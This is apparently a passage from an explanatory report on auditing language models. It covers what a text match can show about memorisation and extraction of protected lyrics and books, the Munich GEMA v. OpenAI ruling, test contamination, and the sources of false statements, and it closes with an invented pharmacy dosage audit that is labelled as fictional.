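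Bad examples can do harm, however. Ross taught participants six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Participants found a new problem with a similar story easier when it required the same principle, but when it required a different one, they did worse than on problems with an unrelated story. Reed asked people to judge how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another, and they sometimes preferred a problem that looked similar but needed a different method. Novick found that expert mathematicians rejected misleading examples more quickly than novices did. If the same holds for retrieved text, neighbours will help readers who already know the subject more than those who rely on the model for information.

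These experiments tested how people solve problems, which is a different task from predicting what a model will do. A direct test would show the neighbours to one group of readers and withhold them from another, then change the text and ask both groups what the model will predict. Asking readers only whether the model is right would be a weaker test of understanding, because an explanation can help people spot errors without being faithful. In the rugby example, the experimenter could replace the New Zealand team with a Welsh one. Readers who think "impact on the" produced the match would expect the Warbrick sentence to keep its weight, and running the search again would show whether they were right.

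## What can an auditor conclude from a match?

Auditors of language models may want to know whether a model reproduced protected or private text, whether its training data included the questions used to test it, where a false statement came from, or whether deleting a text will change what the model does. A matching passage is often the first evidence they have. It can be nearly enough to answer one of these questions but of little help with another.

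### Did the model reproduce protected or private text?

A match shows that an output and a protected text share wording. To find out whether the model can produce the text from its parameters, researchers try to extract it. In the standard test, they give the model the first part of a training passage (the prefix), and it has to produce the rest (the suffix) exactly, always choosing its most probable token. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 25 tokens for each part when they ran this test before and after deleting text.

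Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so this test misses some of the text they might reproduce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead calculate the probability of the whole suffix by multiplying its tokens' probabilities. In one example, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters would produce the exact suffix of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 0.143, or about once in seven attempts. The passage would fail the standard test because the model's most probable tokens lead to a slightly different text. The researchers count a suffix as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. A 50-token suffix reaches this level only if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities is at least about 0.87.

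Near-verbatim extraction also accepts small differences, here up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Nobody can check every variant, since replacing two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion. Decoding-constrained beam search looks only for the likely ones. It builds continuations one token at a time, extending each with the 40 most probable next tokens and keeping the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. The search can miss some variants, so this sum is a lower bound on the true probability. For the *Gatsby* passage the sum is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling can require about 100,000 samples.

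The table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages the researchers could extract from OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Many of the additional cases differ only trivially from the original. With the largest Llama 2 model and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 suffixes passed only when small edits were allowed, and 80% of these had no chance of appearing word for word. In one, the only difference was a space after a dash. An auditor who searched the outputs for exact copies would miss these cases.

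A model can also reproduce text that it has not memorised, if the text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles written after its training. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the false-positive rate rested on a single match, to text the model had in fact trained on.

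They turn this comparison into a test for a single suspect text. An auditor scores the text, for example by the probability of its suffix, and gives N comparison texts that the model can't have seen the same treatment. Then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison texts that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If none of 99 comparison texts scores as high as the suspect text, the p-value is 0.01. The test would give a p-value this low for at most 1% of texts outside the model's training data, provided that the comparison texts resemble the suspect text in source, format and length.

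The comparison also reveals when a prompt can make a model produce a quotation it hasn't memorised. In one published method, researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and treat success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2. They then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

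A failed extraction proves even less, since another prompt might succeed. Some memorised text is also too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues set a threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 gave to any passage in a recent Dan Brown book, excluding its quotations from older texts. Passages covering 68.5% of Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded that threshold, but only 12.3% of the book would be nearly certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the lowest probabilities that counted, a passage would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts per second. The 68.5% figure is more relevant to whether the parameters contain the book, and the 12.3% figure to what users are likely to see. The 68.5% figure also depends on a single comparison book, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

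Neither kind of extraction shows that the model needed this particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured that directly. (Chiyuan Zhang, who led this work, is not the Zhang who led the work on PAWS.) They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and calculated for each document

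$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

where accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. A news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, so models that had trained on it got 28 percentage points more of its tokens right. Two almost identical notices about share options, one for a property company and one for a clothing company, scored only 0.036 each, because models that had missed one notice had learned the template from others. Suppose that a text occurs ten times in the data. Of the models that lack one particular copy, 92% will have trained on at least one of the other nine.

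A low score therefore doesn't rule out that a model can reproduce a text. Song lyrics that appear on a thousand websites could score close to zero even though every model can reproduce them. The measure is better suited to private text, such as a letter that appears only once.

### How a court weighed a match

GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich regional court (LG München I) decided mostly in GEMA's favour. According to its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and ChatGPT answered with recognisable but partly altered versions. It had not searched the web, so the lyrics could not have come from a retrieved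 page, and both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data.

The judges held that comparing known training data with the output can establish memorisation, provided that the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. They ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. OpenAI objected that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a prompt of thirteen puzzles whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. One puzzle asked for six times six, which supplied the number in the song "36 Grad". The judges answered that GEMA's plain questions were not comparable. OpenAI's prompt gave the model the words one by one, so its success doesn't show whether the model had memorised the lyrics.

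The Munich judgment expressly treats the use of the lyrics in training as undisputed, although Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the match convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data. Auditors who want to follow the court's reasoning without such an admission must also show that the model trained on the text. For these cases, the judges name other methods, which measure how certain the model is of each word.

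In the passages where they assess the match, the judges don't compare it with lyrics the model couldn't have seen. This probably makes no difference for whole verses, given how rarely OLMo 2 reproduced 50 unseen tokens. It could matter for a short refrain made of common phrases.

LG München I also decided that lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are a copy under copyright law, even if nobody can point to a separate file. An auditor cannot settle that legal question by comparing texts. OpenAI has appealed, arguing that models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno (LG München I, 2026). *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter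 The Freelance, reports that the judges again found memorisation and that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

Developers often look for test questions in the training data by searching for shared strings. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that GPT-4's developers searched for shared runs of 50 characters, and Llama 3's developers for shared runs of eight tokens. A match shows that the string is in the data, but not that the answer is there too or that the model scored higher because of the overlap.

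Such a search can produce both false positives and false negatives. The words "Which of the following statements best describes the role of" could begin hundreds of exam questions, so an eight-token rule may flag a question that the model has never seen. If the test asked "Which port does the ferry to Skye leave from?", the rule would miss the page "Boats for Skye sail from Mallaig", which gives the answer but shares no long run of words with the question. The number of matches can therefore be higher or lower than the number of questions the model has effectively seen.

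To find out whether matches raised the score, an auditor can compare the model's score on the matched questions with its score on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, much as researchers compare perplexity with and without overlapping text. The auditor can also reword the matched questions without changing their meaning. If the score then drops, the model probably relied on the original wording, unless the new versions are harder to understand.

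When the training data are secret, the auditor can give the model the first half of each question and see whether it completes the second. The auditor can estimate how often the model would do this without having seen the question by testing it on questions written after its training. Researchers disagree about what a completion proves. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models could complete passages even when the training data no longer contained exact copies, and they conclude that definitions of membership based on shared strings are inadequate. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies remained, so these passages were still members in the sense that matters. For test questions, the second view seems more useful, because a model that has trained on a slightly altered question has had the same chance to learn the answer.

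### Where did a false statement come from?

If a false statement in a model's answer also appears in its training data, the model could have learned it there. A matching page on the live web doesn't establish even that, because its author may have written it after the model was trained or copied it from a chatbot. Auditors should therefore check the page's date and whether the training data include it.

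If the system retrieves passages, its log shows which ones it received, and editing them shows which ones affected the answer. Without retrieval, the most direct test is to compare models trained with and without the suspect page. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence:

$$\text{infl}(x \to x') = \text{accuracy on } x' \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{accuracy on } x' \text{ without it}$$

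Here x is the page and x′ is the false answer. The 400 models already trained can be reused for every such pair, but each has only about 112 million parameters. Repeating the training with a current large model would be far too expensive for most auditors.

A widely repeated falsehood has no single source, so it makes more sense to test the pages that contain it as a group. Auditors who can't retrain the model can use gradient-based estimates to find candidates, but they can usually report only a list of pages that may have contributed to the prediction.

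### Will deleting a text change the behaviour?

Deleting an entry from a kNN-LM's datastore guarantees that the entry contributes nothing to later predictions. Removing a whole passage requires deleting the entries for all of its tokens. Even then, traces of the passage can remain in the vectors for the words that follow it, because the model computed those vectors with the passage as context. Removing these traces requires recomputing the vectors without the passage. Any other copies of the passage in the datastore also remain available for retrieval.

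The base model is a bigger obstacle if it trained on the same text. Suppose a stored sentence contains somebody's address and supplies all of the neighbour probability for the street name. The base model also trained on the sentence and gives the name a probability of 0.40. With λ at 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55. Deleting the stored sentence lowers this only to 0.30, even if no other neighbour ends in that name. If the base model had not trained on the address and gave the name a probability of only 0.001, the deletion would lower the final probability from about 0.25 to less than 0.001.

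*SILO Language Models* (2023) proposes a design that comes close to the second case. The base model trains only on text with permissive licences, and text that carries legal risk goes into the datastore. Rights holders can opt out by having their text removed from the datastore, which also makes it possible to attribute predictions to individual sentences. The base model alone did well on the kinds of text that the licensed data covered and poorly on others. Adding a datastore greatly reduced, and sometimes closed, the performance gap with Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions. Larger datastores helped more. The base model may still have trained on traces of text whose author has opted out, because a freely licensed article can quote a novel that isn't freely licensed.

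Later systems that replace the datastore with a trained network, such as Memory Decoder, lose this advantage, because deleting an entry after training doesn't change the network. Deleting a text from an ordinary model's training data has no effect until someone retrains the model, and even then near-copies of the text may be enough for it to produce the same words.

The best check is to delete the text from a copy of the system, then repeat the prompts that produced it and reworded versions of them. Running these prompts again with retrieval switched off shows what the model can still produce from its parameters.

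### A wrong dosage

An invented example shows how these checks work together. A pharmacy uses an assistant that searches a collection of web pages and puts the results into a language model's prompt. When asked about quarnidol, a fictional painkiller, the assistant answers, "Adults can take 40 mg of quarnidol every four hours." An auditor finds the exact sentence on a health blog.

Suppose an assistant wrongly says that a painkiller can be taken every four hours, and an auditor finds the same sentence on a blog. The assistant's search may have returned the blog, and the model may have repeated it. The model may instead have learned the sentence in training, or learned the same error from pages that word it differently. It may also have guessed, since many painkillers are taken every four hours. Or the blogger may have copied the assistant.

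The auditor first saves the question, the model version, the settings and the retrieved passages, then asks the question 100 times. The assistant gives the four-hour interval in 62 of the 100 runs. The official leaflet gives an interval of twelve hours, so the assistant's answer is wrong and the blog post is not evidence for it. The blog post is two years older than the assistant, so its writer could not have copied the interval from the assistant. The log shows that the model received both the blog post and the leaflet.

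Next, the auditor changes what the model receives and asks another 100 times for each version.

| What the model received | Runs with "every four hours" |
|---|---|
| The original passages | 62 |
| The passages without the blog | 21 |
| The blog with "six" in place of "four" | 14 |
| The blog with "can take" changed to "must never take" | 38 |
| No passages | 24 |

The blog is clearly a cause. Removing it lowers the error by 41 points, and chance variation could explain only about 12. With "six" in the blog, 55 of the answers give a six-hour interval. Some of the blog's effect comes from its wording, because even the version with "must never take", which warns against the dose, leads to more wrong answers than no blog at all.

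The remaining errors may still come from the training data. A search for the exact sentence finds two pages. The auditor then reads every page that mentions quarnidol and finds three more that recommend the same dose in different words, "six 40 mg tablets a day, evenly spaced". To see whether the five pages matter, the auditor asks the model about 20 similar drugs without any retrieved passages, choosing drugs for which no training page gives a four-hour interval. For seven of them, the model gives that interval in at least 24 of 100 runs. The formula of Cooper and colleagues gives (1 + 7) / 21 = 0.38, so the errors about quarnidol without retrieval are no more frequent than guessing would explain. The five pages may still have had some effect, but measuring it would require retraining.

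The auditor could word the finding like this:

In the version tested, the assistant gave a dosing interval of four hours for quarnidol, instead of the correct twelve, in 62 of 100 runs. Removing one retrieved blog post reduced the error to 21 runs, and changing the interval in the post changed most of the answers. The post was therefore a cause of the error in this version. Part of its effect came from its wording, since a warning against four-hour dosing also made the error more frequent. Without retrieval, the error was about as common as for similar drugs. Five pages in the training data also recommend four-hour dosing, but the tests do not show whether they contributed. Deleting the post should make the error less frequent but will not eliminate it.

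If the auditor had stopped after finding the blog, they could have reported only that a web page contains the same false sentence and that its effect on the answer is unknown. If the exact search had found nothing, they could have reported that no page in the searched data contains the sentence, though other pages might still recommend the same dose in different words.
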